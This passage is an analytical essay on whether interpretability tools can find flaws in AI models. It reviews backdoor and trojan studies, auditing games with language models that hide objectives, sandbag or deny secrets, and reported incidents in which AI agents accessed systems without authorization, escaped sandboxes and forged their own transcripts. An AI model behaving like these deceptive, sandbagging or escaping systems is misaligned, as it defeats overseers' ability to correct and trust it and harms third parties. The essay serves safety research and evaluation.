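The flaw in the rifle example would be hard to find with an atlas, because an atlas doesn't record which things appear together in a photograph. The game as Hubinger describes it also uses only networks that have been tampered with, and the investigators know this. They may name the wrong flaw, but the game can't measure how often they would report a flaw in a sound network. Measuring that requires including unaltered networks, which only some of the later experiments did.

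### Planted flaws in image classifiers

None of the experiments described here tested an activation atlas, though two of them included feature visualization.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted spurious correlations in classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs by adding a signal (a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. To confirm that a network had learned the correlation, they added the signal to pictures that it assigned to other classes and measured how often its answer changed to the class paired with the signal. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

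The researchers then tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps; TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user supplies; and a ranking of the training pictures by their influence on an answer. When they knew what to look for, heat maps and TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes but did poorly on the blur.

The heat maps also gave false alarms, highlighting the tag for normal models that ignored it. The team scored each map by its similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the planted signal, with 1 meaning identical. For dog photographs with the tag, the maps of faulty models scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the method, and those of normal models scored between 0.73 and 0.81. A person looking at either set would probably conclude that the model relied on the tag.

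In a separate study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some received a warning about possible spurious signals. Without the warning, participants gave faulty models a median rating of 3 when they saw any of the explanations and 4 when they saw only the model's predictions. They gave normal models a 4, or a 3 if they saw the ranking of training pictures. The explanations made people slightly warier of faulty models than predictions alone did, but a 3 is only the middle of the scale. The only group whose median fell to 2 had both the warning and TCAV. That group hardly needed an interpretability tool, since anyone who suspects a tag can add it to other pictures and see whether the answers change, as the researchers did.

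*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputed the general conclusion. It proposed a score for comparing all types of explanation when the user does not know the signal, and argued that some may be effective. But even if the explanations of faulty models differ measurably from those of normal ones, a person still has to notice the difference, and Adebayo's participants mostly did not.

The experiment closest to the atlas is in Denain and Steinhardt's *Auditing Visualizations* (2022). They collected 24 abnormal versions of the classifier ResNet-50 and 12 normal ones that differed from each other only in the random numbers used in training. One of the five tools they tested was the "caricature", a feature visualization of the activations that a single photograph causes in a layer. An atlas icon is made with nearly the same calculation, applied to an average of many activation vectors.

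People did not judge these pictures. A program measured how different a model's visualizations looked from those of the normal models, averaged over 50 ordinary photographs:

$$A = \frac{\text{average distance from the suspect model to the normal models}}{\text{average distance between the normal models}}$$

Denain and Steinhardt counted an abnormal model as detected if its average score was higher than that of all 12 normal models. Under that rule, a thirteenth normal model would have about a 1 in 13 chance of being wrongly flagged, which is a tolerable false alarm rate.

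All five tools did well on the ten models whose training had changed drastically, and caricatures caught every one. Most of those models also had noticeably lower accuracy on ordinary test photographs, however, so an outside tester would have seen that something was wrong. The other 14 had subtler faults:

| Planted fault | Number of models | Caught by caricatures | Caught by integrated gradients (a heat map) |
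|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the answer) | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Class number printed on some training pictures | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| One class missing from the training data | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in the training data | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Caricatures caught half of the subtle faults. Their record on printed class numbers is discouraging for the atlas, because that fault is a spurious correlation, like the model's association of noodles with woks. Their perfect score on backdoors shows that the visualizations of backdoored models looked unusual, not that anyone could identify the trigger from them. When Denain and Steinhardt tested whether caricatures could be used to identify the pictures on which a model misbehaved, the results were close to chance for most layers and faults, though the latest layer they examined did fairly well on backdoors.

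The method also needs a dozen normal copies for comparison, which an auditor of a single finished model is unlikely to have. Denain and Steinhardt call this kind of test "counterauditing" and argue that regular audits need it in order to be reliable.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, asked people to identify the flaw itself. The researchers planted 12 "trojans" in a ResNet50, each an association between a trigger and an unrelated class. Four triggers were small pasted patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole picture, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were ordinary objects already in the photograph, such as a fork, which made the network answer "cicada". The researchers planted the patches and styles by altering and relabelling about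 one training picture in 3,000, and planted the ordinary objects by changing only labels.

They first tested 16 heat-map tools, and made the task easy by supplying pictures that contained the trigger. Most struggled to mark the trigger better than a simple edge detector, which uses only the picture and not the network.

They then tested nine tools that generate or select pictures to show what triggers a given answer. The tools included four versions of feature visualization, the optimized adversarial patches of Brown and colleagues, and SNAFUE. Groups of 100 people, 1,000 in total, each saw the output of one tool, or of all nine together, and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool got people above 50% on average. Suppose that people either recognize the trigger or guess blindly. A score of 50% then means that they recognized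 it only about 43% of the time, because

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \approx 0.50$$

A real auditor would not have a list of eight options with the answer on it.

Two versions of feature visualization, which build the picture out of waves of different frequencies, showed no convincing sign of success, but one that used a small neural network to draw a picture for the target class's output neuron was among the four best tools. Visualizing hidden neurons worked less well, perhaps because several neurons together represent a trigger and many of the pictures are irrelevant to it. The atlas was designed to avoid this problem by mapping combinations of neurons, so the result is stronger evidence against inspecting neurons one at a time than against atlases.

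Casper and colleagues did not include a tool that used only the network's inputs and outputs. Still, the other three leading tools, including SNAFUE, all search for pictures that change the network's answer, and looking at its hidden parts helped people less. All nine tools combined did slightly better than any single tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. No tool worked on the flaws triggered by an image's style.

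### Planted flaws in language models

Researchers call a language model with a planted flaw a "model organism". In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues extended the auditing game to language models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the automated scorers used in training, and then trained it not to admit this. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it. Some teams identified it by inspecting features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activation vectors into more readable features. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) therefore count the experiment as a success for sparse autoencoders in *The Model Organism Lottery*.

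This is the best result in the literature for interpretability in a blind test with people. However, the teams could use several techniques, some of which needed only the model's text, so the success can't be credited to any one of them. There were also only four attempts, all on one model. A procedure that works half the time would succeed in at least three of four attempts 31% of the time.

Later studies replaced the human investigators with AI agents, which can repeat an investigation hundreds of times without remembering the answer from one run to the next. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed a coded instruction, and one answered questions as if it knew the user's gender. Another language model then tried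 to guess the secret. Tools that read the trained model's activations, including sparse autoencoders, consistently helped the guessing model beat simple baselines. But the most effective technique was prefilling, a form of outside testing that uses only text. The investigator writes the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue.

The largest comparison so far is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. The behaviours included flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of praising Anthropic's researchers. Each was planted in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. The resulting models were then trained not to confess, using each of two methods, which made 56 models in total. An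 investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all used only the target's inputs and outputs. In each, a helper model wrote a wide variety of prompts, ran the target on them and gave the results to the agent. The best tool had the target continue raw text with no chat format, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. The other two had the target write the user's messages (53.2%) or continue a prefilled answer (51.6%). Without the helper model, the same techniques were no better than plain chat.

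Tools that used the model's internals did worse than these three, and their usefulness depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the tougher method of preventing confessions, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. One tool steered the model's activations towards honesty, which cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

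Interpretability tools did help in some cases. In one group of models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The agent used the autoencoder's features for regulation and criticism of government to decide what to ask about. Activation oracles raised the count to 14, but two of the outside tools each reached 15.

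Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an investigator can fail to use the right evidence even when a tool reveals it. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigating agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Carter's team faced the same difficulty in interpreting a shiny metal object on a plot about divers, though they could choose which cases to report.

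*Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that outside methods perform well but are limited because they do not explain what causes a flaw. A tester may discover that threatening to delete a model gets it to break a safety rule, and still not know which part of the model failed or why. That is a fair reason to want interpretability, but it concerns what auditors can do after finding a flaw, not how many flaws they find.

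AuditBench does not penalize false alarms, since the agent could be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did penalize them. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability by deliberately doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The others were decoys with harmless oddities, such as frequent use of double negatives. An opposing team had to tell the two kinds apart, and it misclassified most of the models in both rounds of the game. It struggled mainly with the decoys, whose odd behaviour looked suspicious in transcripts.

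Examining the models' internals worked better than outside testing here. Simple classifiers called probes, which read signs of deception from a model's activations, flagged one of the sandbagging models, while reading transcripts did not reliably do so. But the double negatives also set off the probes. The team's most effective method, which used neither approach, was to train each model on a single correct answer to a test question. This brought every sandbagging model back to full performance, though it sometimes improved a decoy as well.

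False alarms matter more when real faults are rare. If 5 of 100 models are faulty, a tool that flags 80% of faulty models and 20% of sound ones will flag 4 faulty models and 19 sound ones. An auditor would then need some other way to tell them apart.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) shows the same imbalance in a tool that sees only a model's predictions. A language model queried 32 medical prediction models and found the planted flaws in 96% of runs, but it also reported many problems that the researchers could not confirm when they checked them against the model.

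Wu and Che, whose shared dictionary lets researchers compare features across language models, planted three objectives in each of two models. One objective was to promote a fictional dessert brand. They ranked features by contrasting text in which the model pursued the objective with text in which it did not, and the feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six cases. However, an investigator with those transcripts would already have seen the model pursue the objective. The experiment shows that the features accurately describe a known difference, but leaves open whether they would help anyone find an unknown one.

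### Are planted flaws a fair test?

All of these scores indicate how well the tools would find natural flaws only if planted flaws are about as hard to find, and there are reasons to think planted flaws could be easier or harder.

Planted flaws may be too easy to find to be a realistic test. Casper and colleagues noted that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong association, so finding one may be much easier than debugging a real network. Their smiley emoji trigger worked on 95.8% of pictures, and most of their other patches and styles did about as well. The ordinary objects they used as triggers worked 31% to 43% of the time, much closer to the two in five that Carter's team reported for its patches. In language models, the extra training that plants a flaw is usually narrow and leaves traces that have little to do with how flaws arise naturally.

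Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the training method used to plant a flaw affects whether interpretability tools find it. They planted three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters, in small language models. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that every version of a quirk showed up about equally often. The tools' scores still varied widely between versions, which suggests that they were not simply detecting the quirk. The ranking of the training methods also changed from one quirk to another. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but 16.3% of the time in fresh models that learned it only by imitating the outputs of one of those models. The tools did better when they could compare a model with its version from before the quirk, which auditors of a real system often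 cannot do.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical question-answering models. Measures of a planted flaw's realism correlated with how easily auditors could find it, but the study did not establish that one caused the other.

A more direct test of the tools uses behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search tens of thousands of ordinary prompts for surprising responses and then edit the prompts to find the cause. Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then gave other agents the original conversation and asked them to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some of these agents could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders,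 or a tool that describes activation vectors in plain language.

None of the three tools improved the predictions, although all three had helped in earlier games with planted flaws. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted secrets are easier to find because they tend to show up in the activations as concepts the conversation does not mention, which an investigator can look for. The cause of a natural mistake is usually something in the conversation itself, such as the word "max". The tools' output included both that word and the mistake but hardly ever linked them. For the edits that did change behaviour, the plain-language tool's output explicitly gave a cause in only 0.6% of cases.

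This is the most damaging result for Premise C among the language-model studies, but the task was narrower than the atlas team's. The agents already knew about the strange behaviour and had a proposed cause to judge, while Carter's team had neither when it noticed the stitching. Defenders of these tools often say they are useful for suggesting hypotheses, not for confirming them. Karvonen's team examined four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a model's behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could guess the cause each time from a description of the behaviour alone. Nobody could have guessed the baseball's effect this way, because nobody had seen the behaviour until Carter's team pasted a baseball into an image.

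Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor's opponents built their models to defeat the investigators, as a malicious developer might, and included decoys, which a flaw that arises by accident would not have. The sandbagging models could underperform without reasoning about it first, so they left no written reasoning to read. All of the AuditBench models were trained not to confess. A classifier that confuses stitching with teeth has had no such training, so it should be easier to audit in that respect.

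The usual reply to the objection is that the test is still informative when a tool fails it. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark that trains simple decision rules into language models and asks agents to predict the models' answers, gives up some realism so that the right answer is known exactly. It argues that if current methods struggle in such a favourable setting, they are unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing real systems. This reply holds only if planted flaws are easier to find than real ones. It works well against the heat maps that could not beat an edge detector with the trigger in plain view, but it is much weaker for the sandbagging game, where the investigators faced opponents who were trying to beat them.

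Success at finding planted flaws may reflect how they were planted. Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend testing each tool on many versions of a flaw, including versions that a model learned by imitation, and not treating the result from any single model as meaningful. By that standard, three teams out of four succeeding is a promising start. Nobody has tested the activation atlas in any of these games, so it has no detection rate.

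## From finding a flaw to stopping it before release

Finding a flaw prevents no harm until someone acts on it. Premise D is that developers can act before release, and that what worked on InceptionV1 will carry over to the systems safety researchers worry about. The first half relies on the second try that Hubinger described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, in which developers discard a model and try again if they find that it has learned a potentially dangerous proxy. A proxy here is a rule that worked in training but differs from the one they intended. In a comment, Olah called the post "a pretty accurate description" of his views.

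InceptionV1 trivially meets Hubinger's condition that the AI must not be trying to deceive the tools. But the atlas team had no release to stop, and they altered photographs and left the network unchanged. They would have had time to audit a new model, since an atlas takes several minutes to several hours to make. However, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes atlases as "inadequate to really help researchers iterate on models", partly because nobody can usefully compare the atlases of two versions of a model.

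### What a second try is worth

Suppose that a share $f$ of training runs produce a flawed model. An audit catches a share $d$ of the flawed models and wrongly rejects a share $a$ of the sound ones, and the developers keep retraining until a model passes. The chance that the model they release is flawed is then

$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{f(1-d)}{f(1-d) + (1-f)(1-a)}$$

If half of all training runs produce a bad model, and the audit catches 80% of bad models and rejects 20% of good ones, then $0.1/(0.1+0.4)$, or 20%, of the models that pass are bad. Reducing the risk from 50% to 20% is well worth a few extra training runs.

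If every run produces the flaw, though, $f$ is 1 and so is the result, unless the audit is perfect. The developers would train five models on average and release a flawed one. A new network trained on the same photographs would probably learn the link between noodles and woks again, for example. Retraining is more likely to remove a flaw that arose by accident in a single run, such as the one behind the igloo patch, which fooled only the scene classifier Mu and Andreas had studied. So developers need to know roughly what caused a flaw to judge whether retraining will help.

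An audit helps less when some flawed models can deceive it. Suppose 40% of training runs produce a model with an ordinary flaw, 10% produce a model that fools the tools every time, and 50% produce a sound model. If the audit catches 80% of the ordinary flaws and never rejects a sound model, then out of every 100 models it passes 8 with ordinary flaws, 10 deceptive ones and 50 sound ones. The released model is less likely to be flawed (26% instead of 50%) but more likely to be deceptive (about 15% instead of 10%).

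Discarding a few models is at least a mild form of selection. Olah also hoped that developers could use interpretability during training, rewarding a model for reaching its answers in the right way. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which he co-wrote, warns that developers would then be training the model to look right in their interface, which "may lead to the model fooling us".

### Repairing the network

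The natural response to the baseball flaw in InceptionV1 would be to repair the network, since discarding it would be excessive. Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that the next step would be to use interpretability "to actually fix the network". He added that this would also require methods for tweaking networks, which researchers don't normally count as interpretability research.

At mixed5b, where each logit is a weighted sum of activations, a simple repair is easy to write down. Let $u$ be the direction in activation space that stands for noodles and $w$ the weights for "wok". A developer can replace $w$ with

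$$w' = w - \frac{w \cdot u}{\|u\|^2}\,u$$

so that $w' \cdot u = 0$ and noodles no longer affect the wok's score. In an invented example with two neurons, $w = (2, 1)$ and $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The noodles originally contribute $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$. The new weights are $(0.8, -0.6)$, and the contribution is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. But suppose that the direction $(1, 0)$ stands for a deep, round pan. Its contribution to "wok" drops from 2 to 0.8, because the two directions overlap. Where a network packs many features into few dimensions, an edit to one of them will often disturb others.

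This repair would fail badly on the baseball. If the network produces the same vector for stitching as for teeth, a developer who stops the stitching from counting as evidence of a shark also stops the teeth from counting. The network would need more training to learn to tell them apart in an earlier layer.

Later researchers took Shah's next step on a small scale by repairing flaws like the noodle one. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues used their neuron descriptions to find neurons sensitive to printed text in a classifier that had learned to rely on it. Deleting those neurons made the classifier more robust. Neuhaus and Augustin's team devised a correction that makes an ImageNet classifier rely less on the spurious features they had catalogued, without retraining it. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an online critique from August 2023, lists several projects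 that label the neurons of vision models, including those of Hernandez and of Mu and Andreas, and objects that they "have not changed the way we try to make vision systems more robust".

Developers mostly fix language models by training on their behaviour. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, describes how Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and privacy violations. For each one, Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models with them. It found fixes for all ten that improved scores on public tests without making the models less capable. Those tests measure what a model does, so Claude could fix a failure without first explaining it.

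It is harder to tell whether such fixes hold in other situations. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A test that covers the same narrow contexts as the training can't expose this. Interpretability could, if it showed whether the training had changed the cause of a failure, and this seems to be the best way for it to help with repair. The tools for this are still mostly at the planning stage. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, complained that current methods "rarely connect understanding to action". He proposed a system in which experts in fields such as medicine could question a model, get explanations in their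 own terms and order specific corrections, and he divided the work of building it into eight open research questions.

### CLIP and the written word

Two years after the atlas, OpenAI's interpretability researchers studied a model that the company was still releasing. OpenAI had announced CLIP, a general-purpose vision system that can match pictures to written descriptions, in January 2021. On 4 March, Goh and colleagues (2021) published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of what CLIP's neurons respond to. They used feature visualization alongside the real images that most activated each neuron, a combination that Geirhos's team later recommended.

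Many neurons in CLIP's last layers respond to an idea in almost any form. One fires for a spider, for the written word "spider" and for the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another fires for both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. By adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog, the researchers made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. The piggy bank neuron is a multi-use feature at a higher level of abstraction, since a piggy bank and a dollar sign look nothing alike. Photographs of handwritten words also often fooled CLIP. This attack is much more practical than adding a baseball to a picture of a whale, because it needs only pen and paper.

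Goh's team published the finding two months after OpenAI announced CLIP, on the same day that OpenAI released the weights of RN50x4, the version the team had studied. The developers therefore knew about the flaw before they released that version, and they released it anyway so that other researchers could examine it too. OpenAI was still deciding whether and how to release larger versions, and hoped that outside research would inform the decision. It later released them. Publishing a research model with a description of its weaknesses is defensible, but the audit affected what OpenAI disclosed about its models more than which models it released.

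Some of the other discoveries were more serious. One neuron associated the Middle East with terrorism. Another fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas, a kind of confusion that WIRED had said in 2019 visualization might help researchers trace. Here researchers found it by looking inside the model, not after a product had offended someone. OpenAI thought such associations would probably remain in any system built on CLIP, whether or not its developers trained it further. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Axios for *Seeing like an AI* that knowing a network's mistakes can help people intervene where a bias is undesirable, but OpenAI announced no such intervention with the paper.

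When Goh's team ran their own photographs through CLIP, it often recognized that a picture was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even identified the neighbourhood. They looked for a "San Francisco" neuron and couldn't find one, nor could they break the ability down into simpler concepts such as "California" and "city". They believed the information was somewhere in the activations, in a more exotic form. The ability to locate photographs matters for privacy, and the team discovered it by using the model rather than by searching its neurons.

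### Keeping up with larger models

Jeff Clune, then a professor at the University of Wyoming, raised the problem of scale when the atlas came out. He told WIRED that it was a useful step forward but of limited use for now. He thought researchers were fighting a losing battle because the growth in computing power "has far outstripped our ability to invent technologies" that make AI models interpretable.

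Olah's view was nearly the opposite. According to Hubinger, Olah thought weak models are hard to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier. Olah expected models to keep getting easier to interpret as they improved, until they reached roughly human ability. After that, their concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien. He also thought that with enough effort people could turn a network into readable code, even if the code were as long as the Linux operating system's kernel.

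Daniel Filan, in a later review of the post, found the evidence weak. He argued that a model might use concepts people would easily understand without anyone being able to recover them. People understand each other's concepts well enough, but neuroscientists can't read those concepts from the wiring of a brain. Olah's team had since published detailed accounts of parts of a vision model, but they did this by inspecting weights and neurons by hand, and Filan did not expect that approach to scale.

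Anthropic later counted more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. At 45 seconds each, the time the reviewer in Neuhaus's study spent on each ImageNet class, one person would need 375,000 hours to review them, or nearly 190 years of full-time work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Researchers now have AI systems write the labels, so labelling is no longer limited by human attention, the constraint Clune and Filan had in mind. Researchers still have to work out which labelled features are a concern, because a feature that looks like a gun may mean that a model is dangerous or just that it can recognize a gun. The 2023 critique emphasizes this problem.

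### Audits of models awaiting release

By April 2025, Anthropic had made something like Olah's audit an official aim. That month Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the ideal tool to an MRI scan. Doctors scan a patient before and after treatment to see whether it is working, and developers might similarly alternate between examining a model and training it. He expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models. He would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, but he described the field as being in a race because he feared that extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He did not want governments to require the scans yet because the practice was too undeveloped for a law to specify what companies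 should do.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025 shows what interpretability can add. The model behaved well in tests for misalignment, but it often recognized that it was being tested, so it might have behaved worse elsewhere. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representations connected with this recognition and ran tests again. The model misbehaved more often, but not enough for Anthropic to hold it back. Outside testers would struggle to do the same, because they can make tests more realistic but can't directly suppress the model's recognition of them. The tools helped the developers judge how far to trust their other tests, which is a more modest job than finding unknown flaws, but perhaps a more useful one. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, cited the audit in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*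 as an influence on his team's plans.

The April 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview went further. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the alignment findings, interpretability tools regularly showed representations of rule-breaking, concealment and strategic manipulation while the model was misbehaving, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. *Overview*, from the same summary, links the model's failures to representations of emotion. When the model repeatedly failed at a task, activity associated with negative emotions rose, and in some cases the model resorted to a shortcut as a signal that the researchers labelled "desperate" peaked. Both findings go beyond what the transcripts could show, but the bad behaviour itself was visible there, so the tools were explaining misconduct more than discovering it.

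Anthropic had also introduced a 24-hour check before its staff could use the model in tools that let it act on their behalf. A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The check missed the most concerning behaviours, which were discovered only later.

Anthropic then decided to give Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, instead of making it generally available. That looks like the kind of decision Olah had wanted audits to inform, but Anthropic's stated reason was the large increase in the model's capabilities. Anthropic had also rated the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5 as very low, and its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report that accompanies a new model, described no new concerning alignment properties. In September, Anthropic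 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from Claude Fable 5.1 as low instead of very low, and attributed the change to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic did not cite a discovery inside the model as its reason for either the limited release or the changed rating.

The incidents weaken the case for relying on checks before release. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems on three occasions, after an error in an outside company's test environment left them connected to the internet. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of its own tests. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and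 security efforts* (2026) that it had described both problems in earlier system cards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, had reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. The developers had found the flaw, published it and released the model, and the flaw then contributed to an incident. Better detection would not have helped much, because they needed a repair that worked or a rule that such a finding must delay a release.

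OpenAI's worst incident that July involved a research model that the company did not intend for production, so a check before release would not have applied to it. Agents running a cybersecurity test escaped the sealed environments meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hubinger had allowed for something like this in 2019, when he wrote that developers should ideally audit continuously as they build more capable systems instead of waiting until just before deployment.

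James Henry, a blogger who builds interpretability tools, found that the reports on the break-in never mention activations or interpretability (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, although the agents had researched how to edit or delete those records. METR found small successful forgeries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It could not question the main model, which OpenAI described as unavailable even to its own researchers. Henry argues that nobody can say interpretability failed, since nobody used it. That is fair, but it doesn't show that interpretability would have worked. He concedes that the tools for analyzing such an episode are young, and he quotes Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, who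 wrote that most techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning those of large models acting over many steps in complex environments.

### The case against, and the best reply

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that researchers mostly use interpretability after someone has discovered a phenomenon by other means. For example, they noticed grokking, a network's sudden jump from memorizing its training examples to handling new ones, by watching test scores, and only then examined the network's internals to find out why it happened. It asks for counterexamples and suggests that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. It also predicts that if DeepMind announced it had caught a language model being deceptive, ordinary prompting would have played the main part.

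The critic also disputes the condition in Hubinger's argument, partly by citing Hubinger's own later writing. Hubinger sorted interpretability into eight levels of ambition, and only the top two offer some means of combating deception. The critic thought the field had reached level two. Hubinger also pointed out that a deceptive model may not be thinking about deception while investigators examine it. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what it would do if it found itself in a jungle. Likewise, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, yet still take the chance when one comes. Even a perfect map of what such a model represented during the audit would contain nothing suspicious.

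The baseball example is about as good an answer as any to the critic's request for counterexamples. The critique can accommodate it, though, because the critic deliberately erred toward claims that were too strong and aimed them at large language models, not small networks. The activation atlas researchers predicted the network's mistake from a picture of its internals before anyone had seen it happen. The gorilla neuron in CLIP is similar, except that researchers already knew what to look for from earlier photo-tagging scandals. Both examples come from vision models, and the better-known audits of language models fit the critic's description more closely.

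The most convincing reply is to accept that an audit can't certify a model as safe. Nanda is optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate" misalignment, but adds that "failure to do so tells us little", in a post that Henry (2026) quotes in *Whatever the Odds*. A baseball that fools the model proves that it has a flaw, but little follows from finding no odd icons in an atlas. On this view, the tools are worth using as one layer of defence among several because they sometimes catch what other methods miss. Nanda doubts that any current line of research will give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but he thinks that helping with the systems that come before it would justify the investment. The weakness of this reply is that Olah's second try depends on audits finding flaws more than occasionally. Developers who release any model that passes are treating the absence of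 findings as evidence of safety, and by Nanda's reasoning it is poor evidence.

The two best-known interpretability teams have moved towards this more modest position. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems where it can measure progress. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and one of its priorities is finding the root causes of past misbehaviour. The 2023 critic faulted interpretability for explaining failures after the fact, but since the incidents of 2026 developers have needed those explanations.

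Anthropic's other main priority is monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models write down less of what they compute, outside methods lose some of their advantage over internal ones. A monitor has an easier task than the atlas team did, because it has to recognize kinds of misconduct that researchers have already described, such as concealment, whereas Carter's team had to notice a fault that nobody had thought of. But a monitor runs constantly while the model works, so a probe that mistakes a harmless habit for deception, as one did with double negatives in the sandbagging game, would raise the same false alarm repeatedly.
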